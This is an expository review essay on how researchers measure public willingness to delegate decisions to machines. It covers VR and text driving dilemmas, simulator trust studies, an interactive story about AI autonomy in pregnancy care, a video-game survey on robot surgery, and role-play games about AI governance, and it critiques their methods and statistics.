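In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with text. In one experiment, 85 people chose between potential victims in realistic 3D scenes and in sparse text displays. About half saw both formats in a headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, while the others saw both on a desktop screen with no time limit. Another 93 people used the headset throughout, with about four seconds for some choices and less than two for others.

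The choices were much the same in every format. People saved children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and the elderly about 10%. A four-second limit made no clear difference, probably because most people without a limit decided about that quickly. Preferences about age weakened when people had less than two seconds, which is consistent with their making more mistakes. Experience with video games had almost no effect, which is evidence against the worry that gamers take virtual victims less seriously.

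The one clear exception came from the experiment with 93 people, in which participants valued the elderly more highly in the 3D scenes than in text. Reading the word "elderly" may make age more prominent than seeing an old person does. Or the figures may not have looked old, since some participants said they needed longer to tell the elderly figures from younger adults. The estimates of how the headset affected preferences about age were also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

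Self-sacrifice is harder to interpret because dying in a simulation has no real consequences. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including a virtual driving experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues with 189 participants. Many of them were willing to die in the simulation if that saved five or more people. In another experiment, with 15 participants, nobody sacrificed themselves. Choosing to die in a simulation is weak evidence against the finding of Bonnefon and colleagues that people would rather not buy a self-sacrificing car.

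### A bus, a truck and two seconds

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 undergraduates at the University of North Florida on a simulator with a steering wheel and a 17-inch monitor. The car travelled at a constant 35 miles per hour, and the brake did not work. A bus and a truck appeared in the left lane, one behind the other. When the car was two seconds away, the vehicle at the back pulled into the student's path. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if it spared the bus, which would normally carry more people.

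| Time from first seeing the vehicles to reaching them | Spared the bus when the truck pulled out | Spared the bus when the bus pulled out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 64.5% | 22.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 83.9% | 64.5% | 74% |
| 7 seconds | 90.3% | 32.3% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more time leads to more utilitarian choices. That held when the truck pulled out, but the average fell when the time increased from five seconds to seven. The dilemma always arose two seconds before impact, so the extra time let students see the two vehicles for longer but gave them no more time to think about the dilemma. Everyone also met the scenarios in the same order, so practice could have affected the results.

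The scoring probably explains much of the large gap between the two kinds of scenario. A student could spare the bus by swerving right or not turning at all when the truck pulled out, but only by steering left into the truck when the bus pulled out. Students swerved right about twice as often as left, a sensible habit in a country that drives on the right. The scoring counted this reflex as concern for the greater number when the truck pulled out, but not when the bus did.

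Nearly two thirds of the students spared the city bus when they had five seconds, but fewer did when they had seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that students may have cared less about a city bus than they would about a school bus, because they associate city buses with fewer, poorer and older passengers. But the bus was the same in both cases, and with only 31 students, the drop may be due to chance.

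An earlier simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues, which Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, shows that last-second choices can reveal little about drivers' moral preferences. It gave 32 drivers about two seconds to react. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% spared the five. When the alternative was to hit nobody, 62.5% avoided the group. The other 37.5% hit five people when they could have hit no one, which can't reflect a moral preference.

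### Which is the better guide to an attitude?

Written and simulated choices agree fairly well when people have about four seconds to choose between victims on a road. They differ most in the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push someone off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis et al., 2016), 10% of people who read about the dilemma thought pushing was acceptable, and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63.3% pushed. The gap varies a lot between experiments; another in Pucci and Gagliardi's review found 43% in virtual reality and 31% in text.

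Sütfeld and colleagues plausibly suggest that road dilemmas are different because most of them involve comparing victims, whereas the footbridge dilemma involves choosing between saving more lives and following a rule against killing someone directly. Driving is also familiar, so people may find it easier to imagine what they would do.

One reason to trust a simulated choice is that people who only read about a dilemma may not foresee how they would react if they could see five people about to die. But a simulator also adds noise. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021), some participants said the choice they made in a headset was an error or an impulse, while nobody who chose on paper gave that reason.

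For self-driving cars, the answers people give after reflection seem a better guide than their split-second choices in a simulator. Engineers write a car's rules months or years before a crash, so they have no reason to copy the mistakes of someone with one second to react. Sütfeld and colleagues argued in 2017 that a car's ethics should follow human decisions made in the same context, but they also treat the inconsistency of rushed human choices as an argument for letting algorithms decide. Simulated choices are more useful for finding out how people would behave as drivers, which is a different question from whether they want a machine to drive.

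### Trust before and after the ride

To study delegation, researchers let the simulated car drive and measure trust. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did this at the Technical University of Munich with a system that steers, brakes and accelerates but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. Participants made five 25-minute city drives, one or two days apart, and filled in a trust questionnaire before and after each. For 22 of them, the system worked perfectly until the last drive. For another 23, it also handed back control five times per drive, with four seconds' warning.

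Trust tended to rise slightly during a drive and slip back before the next one, but it was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without braking or giving any warning, and average trust fell. Two of the 22 people with the near-perfect system hit the barrier, as did one of the 23 who had been taking back control regularly.

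Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing a system's limits restrains people's trust in it. Participants who had experienced those limits reacted faster to the failure, but the evidence about trust is weaker. Their average trust was lower (3.21 against 3.54 on a five-point scale), but it was already lower before their first drive, when they had not yet experienced any limits. The team ran the two experiments months apart and did not randomly assign people to them. The change in trust over the five drives also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

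These results show that a few hours in a simulator can change how much people trust a particular system, and that some of the change lasts for days. They are weaker evidence of willingness to delegate. The experimenters had asked participants to keep the system on as much as possible, so leaving it on was partly obedience. The participants were also mostly young men. Someone can also trust a car to stay in its lane while thinking that no machine should decide whom to endanger.

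In the simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), experimenters asked people over an intercom, eight times per drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment. These ratings can show changes that questionnaires before and after a drive would miss, such as how quickly trust recovers after a failure. However, being asked so often might itself make people warier.

People may have reasons other than trust to hand over control. In the 15-person experiment mentioned above, participants faced crashes both as drivers and as passengers in a self-driving car. Pucci and Gagliardi report that people felt worse and more responsible when they were driving. On uneventful trips, they found being a passenger unpleasant. If this holds up in larger samples, some people may want the machine to take over when someone is going to get hurt, because they don't want to be the one who caused the harm.

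### Everyday driving instead of life and death

A group at North Carolina State University thinks researchers have concentrated on the wrong decisions. Group member Veljko Dubljević argues in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that accidents often start with small choices, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. The group wants to train cars with data on how people judge such choices.

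Its scenarios vary the driver's character, whether the driver obeys a traffic rule, and how the trip ends. In one, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave such scenarios to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the scenarios and the others watched them as animated videos. The ethicists rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The table shows how much each feature raised the rating.

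| Feature | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The format mattered far more here than in the Osnabrück experiments. Readers rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than obeying it, while viewers did the opposite. Viewers hardly cared whether there was a collision. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the readers' preference, which an earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample did not find. The videos' emphasis on character is easier to explain, because they opened with striking scenes of cruelty, such as a man being violent to a stray dog, which may have distracted viewers from a minor collision.

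The team also showed videos to 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, about 3.3 points on the students' personal ratings, while obeying the rule and avoiding a collision each added less than one. These students saw no text versions, so the experiment can't show whether the surrounding screen changed their judgments.

Dubljević is more confident that such results apply widely. In the earlier study, 274 people with advanced philosophy degrees reached similar judgments whatever moral theory they favoured, and he concluded from this that the findings generalise. This agreement is surprising, but it is poor evidence about the public, and the later reversal on rule-breaking suggests that even philosophers' answers depend on the presentation.

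The everyday scenarios are closer to what a self-driving car will do, but every driver in them is human. A car has no character in the sense that an abusive parent does, but Cecchini and colleagues suggest that how it brakes, accelerates and gives way could play a similar role. They plan experiments in which participants do the driving. They also propose putting people in the passenger seat of a car programmed with these moral rules and measuring their trust in it, which would test delegation more directly.

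## Interactive stories about medical decisions

A writer can give a fictional AI any amount of authority without building it, so researchers can use an interactive story to ask people directly whether they would delegate a decision to it. In *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands used a story about a pregnancy to study how much of a medical decision patients would hand to an AI, and whether their answers differ when more is at stake. Only 27 women took part, but the team published its answer options, its counts and many of the women's reasons, so readers can check its conclusions.

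### A pregnancy with a digital twin

The story is about pre-eclampsia, a condition in which a pregnant woman develops persistent high blood pressure. A severe case can permanently damage her organs, and the only cure is to deliver the baby. A baby delivered too early may die or suffer serious complications. Kim and colleagues worked on a project developing a "digital twin" for such patients, a computer model of one woman that uses her health data to predict her risks.

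The reader is the main character and the text addresses her as "you". She has been trying to conceive for six months, becomes pregnant, and decides whether to start collecting data for a digital twin now, later or never. She then faces two medical decisions:

- **Calcium, in week 20.** Her blood pressure has gone up, and her midwife advises a daily calcium tablet of 1,000 milligrams. A wrong dose would not threaten anyone's life.
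- **Delivery, in week 30.** Her risk of pre-eclampsia has increased, and she has to consider when to end the pregnancy by having the baby early. A mistake could be fatal.

At each decision, the reader first says whether she would rather follow the clinician's advice or consult the digital twin. Whatever she answers, she then watches videos of three imaginary AI tools. Each tool represents a different level of AI autonomy, and using none of them is the fourth level. Kim and colleagues used videos instead of working software so that everyone would see the same thing.

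| Level of AI autonomy | Calcium | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | She decides without the digital twin | She decides without the digital twin |
| 1: Calculator | She enters a dose and sees how it affects her risk | She enters a date and sees the risks to her and the baby |
| 2: Virtual Advisor | The AI recommends doses and she chooses | The AI suggests a date, which she can discuss with it before deciding |
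| 3: Virtual Doctor | A sensor measures her calcium and the AI sets the dose | The AI sets the date and informs her gynaecologist |

Kim and colleagues meant the Virtual Doctor to be provocative, but they worried that readers would reject it immediately, so they left the patient some control. She has to approve switching it on, and can stop or overrule it before it acts. Even the highest level is therefore milder than an AI that decides and acts regardless of what the patient wants.

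Finally, the reader picks one of eight answers. Each tool appears twice, alone and with the midwife or gynaecologist, and the other two answers are ways to decide without AI. These options are more useful than a choice between "AI" and "human" because a woman can ask for both a powerful AI and a doctor.

Twelve of the women, aged 30 to 39, read the story on their own and then explained their choices in an interview. Eleven of them had recently given birth and one was pregnant. Another 15, aged 28 to 40, went through the same story online. The team recruited these women through university communities and parents' groups on social media, so the sample was self-selected. But they had all experienced pregnancy, so the situation was much less remote for them than it would be for most survey respondents.

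### What the women chose

| | Calcium (low risk) | Delivery (high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 5 |
| Calculator (AI informs) | 11 | 4 |
| Virtual Advisor (AI recommends) | 9 | 16 |
| Virtual Doctor (AI decides) | 4 | 2 |

Most women wanted some AI, but few wanted it to decide. Of the 24 women who used AI for the calcium decision, six did so without involving the midwife. All 22 who used it to decide on the delivery date wanted the gynaecologist involved, including the two who chose the Virtual Doctor with the gynaecologist's approval.

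In the interviews, the women said a midwife knew things about them that an AI could not measure, such as their pain and stress. Several had seen standard advice fail in their own pregnancies, and one expected the AI to apply cutoff points meant for "average women". Some patients resist medical AI in general because they have the same worry about being treated as a typical case. But many of the women who doubted the AI still wanted it in the conversation, because they expected it to monitor their health more completely and predict more precisely. One said she would want her midwife to explain any disagreement with the app.

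*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also reports a demand for human oversight, in a much larger and more representative sample. In this Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, respondents were generally open to AI taking on administrative and medical tasks, but largely did not want it to work without human review. Only 30% were comfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 60% were uncomfortable. In the Delft story, by contrast, 22 of 27 women used the AI to help choose a delivery date. The two groups were very different, and they were also asked different questions. The women in Delft had seen what the AI would do and could keep their gynaecologist, while survey respondents had to imagine the arrangement for themselves.

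### Did higher stakes change the choice?

Eighteen of the 27 women chose a different level of AI autonomy for the delivery than for the calcium. Ten chose more for the delivery and eight chose less.

| From calcium to delivery | Women |
|---|---|
| Calculator to Virtual Advisor | 8 |
| No AI to Virtual Advisor | 1 |
| Virtual Advisor to Virtual Doctor | 1 |
| Virtual Doctor to Virtual Advisor | 3 |
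| Virtual Advisor to Calculator | 2 |
| Some AI to no AI | 3 |
| No change | 9 |

In interviews, women who moved from the Calculator to the Advisor said they had enjoyed trying out doses themselves, but feared they would overlook the one good option when choosing a delivery date. They wanted the AI to recommend the best option. A woman who moved down from the Virtual Doctor was happy for it to manage her calcium, but wanted to discuss other possibilities when the decision was dangerous. The three who gave up AI altogether were anonymous online respondents, so their reasons are unknown.

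Kim and colleagues conclude that patients are more likely to choose the Advisor over the Calculator when the risk is high. They base this on a chi-square test, which measures how far a table of counts is from what one would expect if two things were unrelated. The test leaves out everyone who chose no AI or the Virtual Doctor. That leaves 20 choices about calcium (11 for the Calculator and 9 for the Advisor) and 20 about delivery (4 and 16). If the type of decision made no difference, each set of 20 should contain about 7.5 choices of the Calculator and 12.5 of the Advisor. The test squares each departure from these numbers, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

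(11 − 7.5)²/7.5 + (4 − 7.5)²/7.5 + (9 − 12.5)²/12.5 + (16 − 12.5)²/12.5 = 5.23

The paper reports the same chi-square of 5.23, but it prints a p-value of 0.0022 when the correct value is about 0.022, probably because someone typed an extra zero. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there is no real effect. The corrected value is still below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

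More seriously, the test is valid only if every choice comes from a different person, but the 40 choices came from 24 women, 16 of whom are in the table twice. (The paper gives the sample size for the test as 20, which matches neither the number of choices nor the number of women.) When the same people choose twice, the appropriate test compares the numbers who switched in each direction. Eight women switched from the Calculator to the Advisor and two switched the other way. If each of the ten had been equally likely to switch either way, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would be 112 in 1,024, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. A 9 to 1 split would have been statistically significant. The data lean the way Kim and colleagues say, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

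There is even less sign that higher stakes made women want more AI overall. Of the 18 women who changed levels, ten moved up and eight moved down. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average level was 1.52 for the calcium decision and 1.56 for the delivery decision. Twelve of the 18 moved to the Advisor, nine from lower levels and three from the Virtual Doctor.

Even with a larger sample, it would be hard to attribute this to the risk. The delivery decision always came second, after the reader had learned that her calcium decision had worked out well. The two decisions also require different levels of medical knowledge. A layperson can make sense of a calcium dose, but to choose a delivery date she has to weigh medical risks to herself against risks to her baby. Some interviewees said that they lacked the clinical knowledge for such a decision, which is a reason to want advice whether or not a mistake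 would be fatal. A vignette experiment could isolate the effect of risk by keeping the decision the same and randomly varying how dangerous it is.

Kim and colleagues see a parallel with an earlier survey experiment, in which people considered high-impact decisions less risky when made by AI than by human experts. The parallel seems loose, because the women in Delft were choosing between kinds of AI, and none of them wanted an AI in place of the gynaecologist when the stakes were high.

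### Health history and personality

The women's medical history may matter more than the type of decision. All 11 women who had experienced pregnancy complications used AI for both decisions, while 6 of the 16 women without such a history refused it at least once. Both women who chose the Virtual Doctor for the delivery had a history of complications. The difference in refusals is more convincing than the result about risk because each woman counts only once, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since its descriptions of the two groups mention ten women with complications, not 11. The team also looked at several personal factors, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

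Two women who were interviewed had similar worries but reacted very differently. One had had gestational diabetes, which left her less inclined to take charge of her own care. She imagined the many appointments pre-eclampsia would bring and wanted to do as little as possible herself, so she let the Virtual Doctor manage her calcium. The other, who did her own research before every appointment, was appalled by the Virtual Doctor and asked "How can an app know when it is best to deliver my kid".

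Kim and colleagues worry that patients who are stressed or have been ill may delegate to an AI for peace of mind and end up relying on it too much. They suggest letting patients adjust how much the AI does, checking from time to time whether they are still satisfied, and sending more vulnerable patients back to a clinician before they delegate. These safeguards seem sensible, but the worry behind them also implies that people can choose "let the AI decide" either because they are confident in the AI or because they are exhausted with being a patient. The answer options do not distinguish between these reasons, and Kim and colleagues could do so only for the women they interviewed.

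### A story in which nothing goes wrong

Every path through the story ends well. The woman who follows her midwife and the woman who installs the calcium sensor both learn that their pregnancies are going fine, with messages such as "You made a good choice". Kim and colleagues designed it this way because they did not want an early bad experience to put readers off exploring the AI tools later. They were also interested in what patients would prefer once they had started using AI, and they thought people would start only if they already trusted it.

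Women who refuse the AI also get a happy ending, so the story doesn't simply advertise AI. But no reader sees the AI make a mistake, so the choices show how much autonomy women would give an AI that works. They may not reliably predict what the same women would want after an error. One interviewee said she would drop the tool immediately if it gave her wrong advice.

The happy endings seem to have affected at least one answer directly. In the last scene, set three years later, the reader says on a five-point scale whether she would use the tools in another pregnancy. One woman explained that her answer would be quite positive because the AI had given her "definitely a positive experience" in the story, but the researchers had written that experience. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable AI might have produced different results. Showing a random subset of readers a wrong calcium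 recommendation would have revealed how much autonomy they still wanted to give the AI over the delivery.

Kim and colleagues' other design choice was to keep only the online respondents who rated their confidence in their choices as high, which excluded two of 17. Including those two women could not have changed the totals much. But in a study of what patients prefer, the number who are unsure is one of the findings, and removing them makes preferences look firmer than they were in the full group. The same filter could change the results a great deal in a study of the general public, where far more people might be unsure.

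The interviewees do not seem to have gone through this filter, and several called their preferences tentative. Two who had at first rejected the digital twin wanted to use it by the end, once they had seen what the tools did and how free they would be to ignore the advice. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences change over time and that hospitals should ask again. That is plausible, but each session lasted an hour at most, so the women may still have been forming a view of something they had never had to think about before. They may also have been polite, as Kim and colleagues admit, because the researcher interviewing them was plainly interested in AI.

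### An android asks about surgery

A small opinion survey in the video game *Detroit: Become Human* reached far more people with a much simpler question. The French studio Quantic Dream released the game in May 2018. It is an interactive story about androids in a future Detroit, made for entertainment, so it is not a serious game. The survey is in the main menu, where a lifelike android called Chloe greets the player.

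According to Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021), the survey had 13 questions, ten of which players could answer before finishing the game. Taking part was voluntary. If a player ignored a question three times, Chloe moved on to another. One question was whether players would "agree to be operated on by a machine" if they needed emergency surgery. Players could answer yes, no or don't know, so those without an opinion could say so, unlike in the Moral Machine.

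Two websites recorded the survey results at different times. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* gives the figures from just before release, when only journalists and online influencers had the game. GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* gives those from 21 June 2018, about four weeks after release.

| | Yes, before release | No, before release | Yes, 21 June | No, 21 June |
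|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept emergency surgery by a machine | 79% | 8% | 73% | 11% |
| Let an android take care of their children | 50% | 22% | 50% | 24% |
| Consider a relationship with a humanlike android | 63% | 19% | 65% | 17% |
| Think technology could threaten mankind | 79% | not given | 72% | 18% |

The fall from 79% to 73% doesn't show that anybody changed their mind, because the two groups were different. The first group were reviewers and video makers who had received the game early. It is also impossible to tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, because the game never showed how many people had answered. The June figure is more useful because it includes people who had bought the game themselves.

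Those people were still an unusual group, since they had chosen a game about androids, owned a console, and agreed to answer questions in a menu. In June, 65% said they spent more than four hours a day on electronic devices. Quantic Dream later reported "millions of answers" worldwide, but each player could give up to 13, so two million answers might have come from about 150,000 people. The studio recorded only the player's country, so nobody can reweight the answers to match a population, the way the Moral Machine team did for the United States.

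Chloe was not a neutral interviewer either. Quantic Dream's staff say they designed the menu to represent the humanisation of androids. The actress adjusted her performance so that players would feel closer to Chloe as the game went on, and the designer of her scene wanted a calm, reassuring and "almost surgical" setting. At the end, players could let her go, and a large majority did. So many then complained about her absence that the studio changed the game to bring her back. Players who have grown fond of an android may be reluctant to tell her that they would refuse a mechanical surgeon.

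However, politeness toward Chloe can't explain all of the players' answers. Nearly three quarters told her that technology could become a threat to mankind, and only half would trust an android with their children. Players apparently distinguished between a machine that treats them once and one that looks after their children. The studio could have measured Chloe's influence by showing half the players the same questions as plain text.

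Players could also see how others had answered. COGconnected's *Detroit* (2018), a news item from the month of release, says that the results appeared as percentages at the end of the survey. Totals shown after a player has answered can't influence that player's answers. But gaming sites published the results within weeks, including those for the question about surgery, so later players may have known before answering that most people said yes. If some of them went along with the majority, they would have enlarged the majority that the next players saw.

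### The same question in a poll

A poll of the general public produced almost the opposite result. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults whether they would want AI-based robots used in their own surgery. Becker's ASC's *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery* reports that 40% would and 59% would not. The 40% figure is 33 percentage points below the share of Detroit players who said yes in June 2018.

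The players' sex can account for only part of the gap. In the poll, 47% of men and 33% of women wanted the robots. Even if every Detroit player had been a man, the expected share would be 47%, which is 26 points below the players' figure. Education might explain a little more, since better-educated people were more open to the idea, but nobody knows how educated the players were. The rest presumably comes from other differences between the players and the public, and from how and when the two groups were asked.

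The four years between the surveys are probably not the main reason. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed surveys of representative samples in 27 European Union countries. The last survey was from March 2017, the year before Detroit came out. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with a robot performing a medical operation on them, from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable). The average was 3.19, up slightly from 2.90 in 2012. The average doesn't show what percentage of people would say yes, and the respondents were Europeans rather than Americans. But the public was evidently not enthusiastic about robot surgeons shortly before Detroit's players expressed enthusiasm for them.

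The European survey also shows why a general question about robots is a poor substitute for one about surgery. The same respondents scored 5.80 out of 9 on a scale of general views of robots, well on the positive side. The two measures correlated at only 0.36, so many people who liked robots did not want one to operate on them. *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?* (Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió, 2021) used the same 2017 survey and found that few respondents had experience with robots: 5.3% had used one at work and 7.5% at home. The interviewers had introduced robots with examples such as a robot cleaner and a helper on the factory floor, which may have made respondents less comfortable with the idea of robotic surgery.

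The wording of the questions matters in two ways. Surgeons already use robots as instruments, so someone who hears about robots being "used" in surgery may imagine a surgeon at the controls. An operation "by a machine" sounds more autonomous, which should have made the players more reluctant than Pew's respondents. But Chloe asked whether players would agree to the operation in an emergency, while Pew asked what people would want. Someone who would much prefer a human surgeon might still agree to a machine if they could die waiting for a human. Neither Chloe nor Pew specified in the question whether a human surgeon was available.

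## Role-playing a government that uses AI

Detroit's players and Pew's respondents said whether they would let a machine operate on them. Governments make such decisions for everyone, including people who object, and someone who would accept a robot surgeon in an emergency might still oppose a law that lets hospitals replace surgeons with robots. Role-play is one way to study attitudes toward such a law. The player takes an office, such as minister or city councillor, and faces a decision about AI. Researchers then try to infer the player's views from the recorded choices, votes or arguments.

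Holding office in a game makes players consider the public and people unlike themselves, which poll questions rarely do. It also gives them a reason to say things they don't believe. Most of the designers wanted to teach or start a discussion, and several published nothing about what their players decided.

### A minister, a spaceship and a courtroom

In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI or Nay-I?*, the player is Minister of Technology in the fictional country of Genovia. The player examines two uses of AI, Face ID (unlocking a device by recognising its owner's face) and public surveillance, and decides whether to allow them. Surveillance cameras can also recognise faces, so a player who allowed Face ID but banned surveillance would be objecting to one use of the technology rather than to the technology itself. Polls about "AI" in general cannot detect this distinction.

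The game's published descriptions give no figures on how players ruled. The paper *AI or Nay-I?* says the game is meant to demystify AI and help the public form a more informed view of it. Players learn how the systems work as they play, so even a full record of their rulings would show the opinions of people who had just been taught about AI. The minister also regulates how others use AI and never has to give it any of her own authority.

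In GAIA (General Artificial Intelligence Assistant), a student project from 2024, the player acts as an AI that maintains a spaceship on a long mission and guides the crew through life-threatening challenges. The player makes decisions that put simulated lives at risk, then reflects on how they would feel if an AI had made those decisions. The students describe the game as an unbiased environment for exploring what people think of AI in positions of power.

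Swapping roles may help players appreciate how hard such decisions are, but it also introduces bias. A human played the "AI" that ran the ship, so it had human values, and one of the main reasons to distrust a real AI is that it might not share them. Players who have just done their best for the crew may also judge the decisions kindly because they made them. The students' summary of the project includes no data on players' decisions or reflections and leaves research for later.

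*Can You Make AI Fairer than a Judge?*, a game from MIT Technology Review, has players adjust an algorithm that courts might use. The algorithm gives each defendant a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to commit another crime, and players set the cutoff above which defendants stay in jail. Lowering the cutoff frees fewer people who will reoffend but jails more people who would not have.

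The harder problem is fairness between groups. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and in each group 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend. The court jails everyone with a high score. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores (jailed) | 50 | 20 |
| Low scores (released) | 50 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
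| Would not reoffend but jailed | 20 | 8 |
| Share of harmless people jailed | 33% | 11% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to go to jail. The court could equalise that risk only by treating people with the same score differently depending on their group. Someone tuning the score therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

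That is a real moral preference, but it concerns how a court should use a risk score, not whether it should use one at all. Researchers can study the second question directly with survey experiments on AI in courts. *Learning about algorithms, inequalities, fairness and ethics through play*, a short guide to such games, lists the courtroom game as an example but gives no results. MIT Technology Review does not seem to have published a tally of players' settings.

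### Six petitions on the way to market

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe a game that comes closer to the question of delegation. The player walks down a street toward a stall that sells organic fruit and vegetables. On the way she meets six characters run by a language model, and each tries to persuade her to sign a petition for a controversial policy. One petition calls for AI judges, and another for free medical care from AI models instead of human doctors. After each conversation the model awards her up to three coins, and she needs at least eight of the possible 18 to buy enough food.

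The model gives players few coins for signing a petition and more for expressing themselves well, reasoning well and arguing persuasively. This removes the temptation to sign everything, but players may argue for whatever they can defend best instead of what they believe. A player who feels vaguely uneasy about AI judges but has a clever argument for them would earn more by making that argument. The wording of the medical petition is also a problem, because someone who signs it may want free care and merely tolerate the AI.

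When the player buys her food, the software erases the conversations and keeps only her final number of coins. This protects her privacy and may make her more candid. But as described, the game could not measure public opinion, because researchers couldn't tell from a total of 11 coins whether she signed the petition for AI judges.

Prégent and Grinbaum present the game as the subject of an exercise for people training in AI ethics, not as a survey. The trainees have to advise the game's designer, and one question they discuss is whether players will misrepresent their beliefs. The scenarios in these exercises are fictional but realistic, so the game may exist only on paper, and there are no player data.

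The game would need few changes to become a useful experiment. Its characters can have a calm or urgent manner and low, medium or high verbal intensity, which makes six possible styles. A researcher could assign these styles to the petitions at random and record the signatures to find out how much support for AI judges depends on how someone asks for it.

### Turning a questionnaire into a city

E-polis, the Greek game in which young people answer political questions as they walk around a city, is an example of a game built around a survey. Political scientists write each question and assign it to a place, such as the main square or the flea market. When a player walks up to a scene there, for example a confrontation between a homeless man and the police, the question appears in a text box. Katsiri, Gazis and Protopapas describe 30 such dilemmas, each with five answers, in *Knowledge representation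 and scalable abstract reasoning for simulated democracy in Unity*.

Each answer represents a political position. Gazis and Katsiri's list includes conservatism, authoritarianism and technocracy (rule by experts). The buildings change to match, and at the end the players vote on the city their combined choices produced.

A survey about AI could work the same way. The player might meet a woman outside a welfare office just after an algorithm has refused her claim, and choose among five answers ranging from letting the algorithm decide to banning it.

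Asking many questions lets researchers check whether a player's answers are consistent. Unlike a questionnaire, the final vote also lets a player find out that she dislikes the society her own answers helped to create. However, she votes on buildings that the designers chose to represent each position, so her vote may reflect her taste in architecture instead of her view of the society.

The shared city also makes the answers less independent. Players cannot talk to each other, but they can see buildings that other people's answers have changed, and Gazis and Katsiri acknowledge that this influences players' decisions. The analysis excludes anyone who does not answer every question, so if people who are bored by politics give up early, the results will overstate young people's political engagement.

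Gazis and Katsiri demonstrated their analysis on invented answers, because data protection law restricted the real ones and the game was still in development. Katsiri and colleagues say the full account of the project is in *Representations of Democracy*, a volume published in Athens in 2025. E-polis is about democracy in general, so it is more useful as a model for a survey on AI than as evidence of what people think about AI.

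### A council for the whole world

TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, developed a board game to capture public attitudes, values and concerns. The players form a "Citizen World Council" that steers the world's technology. As Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ethical playgrounds*, the council makes a series of decisions in which it must balance technological progress against the well-being of society. Players also propose ways to reduce risks and say what excites or worries them.

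The game covers climate engineering, neurotechnologies, digital extended reality (such as virtual reality) and natural language processing, the kind of AI that handles human language. Only the last is clearly about AI, and the project's web page leaves it out.

Players on a citizens' council can presumably speak for themselves, which is an advantage over playing a minister. But the rules may push them toward moderate positions, because the council must not let the balance tip too far either way. A player who would prefer to ban a technology outright has a reason to hold back. The cards may also influence the discussion. The TechEthos (2024) deck for extended reality lists data control, social disconnection and inequality as social factors. If players then bring up inequality, it is hard to know whether they would have thought of it without the card.

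The game was part of a longer workshop, and TechEthos invited "all technology enthusiasts" to play. Such a self-selected group is likely to be more favourable to new technology than the public. Mehnert and colleagues describe the game as a tool for qualitative research, which suits it because it can bring out participants' hopes and worries but cannot show how common those are among Europeans.

### An epidemic in Wafer City

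A French debate game has much better documentation. Adam and Lauradoux (2022), in *Un jeu à débattre pour sensibiliser à l'Intelligence Artificielle*, designed it to teach secondary-school pupils about AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. It takes place in Wafer City, a fictional city of a million people facing an epidemic. The city council has to choose one of three AI products:

- **Eye'Wana** uses cameras, drones and facial recognition to identify people who break health rules and fine them.
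- **Wana'Like** is a free phone app that studies people's online activity and location data, then recommends places that are not crowded and offers discounts there.
- **Wana'Pass** analyses people's medical data every day and gives them points to spend on entering shops, restaurants and museums. Healthier people get more points, and infected people get none.

Moderators divide the pupils at random into five teams, each representing a group of citizens: city-centre workers and shopkeepers, environmentally minded young people, people over 60, technology enthusiasts with little money, and residents of the suburbs and countryside. Each team distributes five points among the products and explains its reasons. The product with the most points out of 25 wins, but the teams then argue and may change their scores. Afterwards, the pupils discuss the real technologies in a debriefing.

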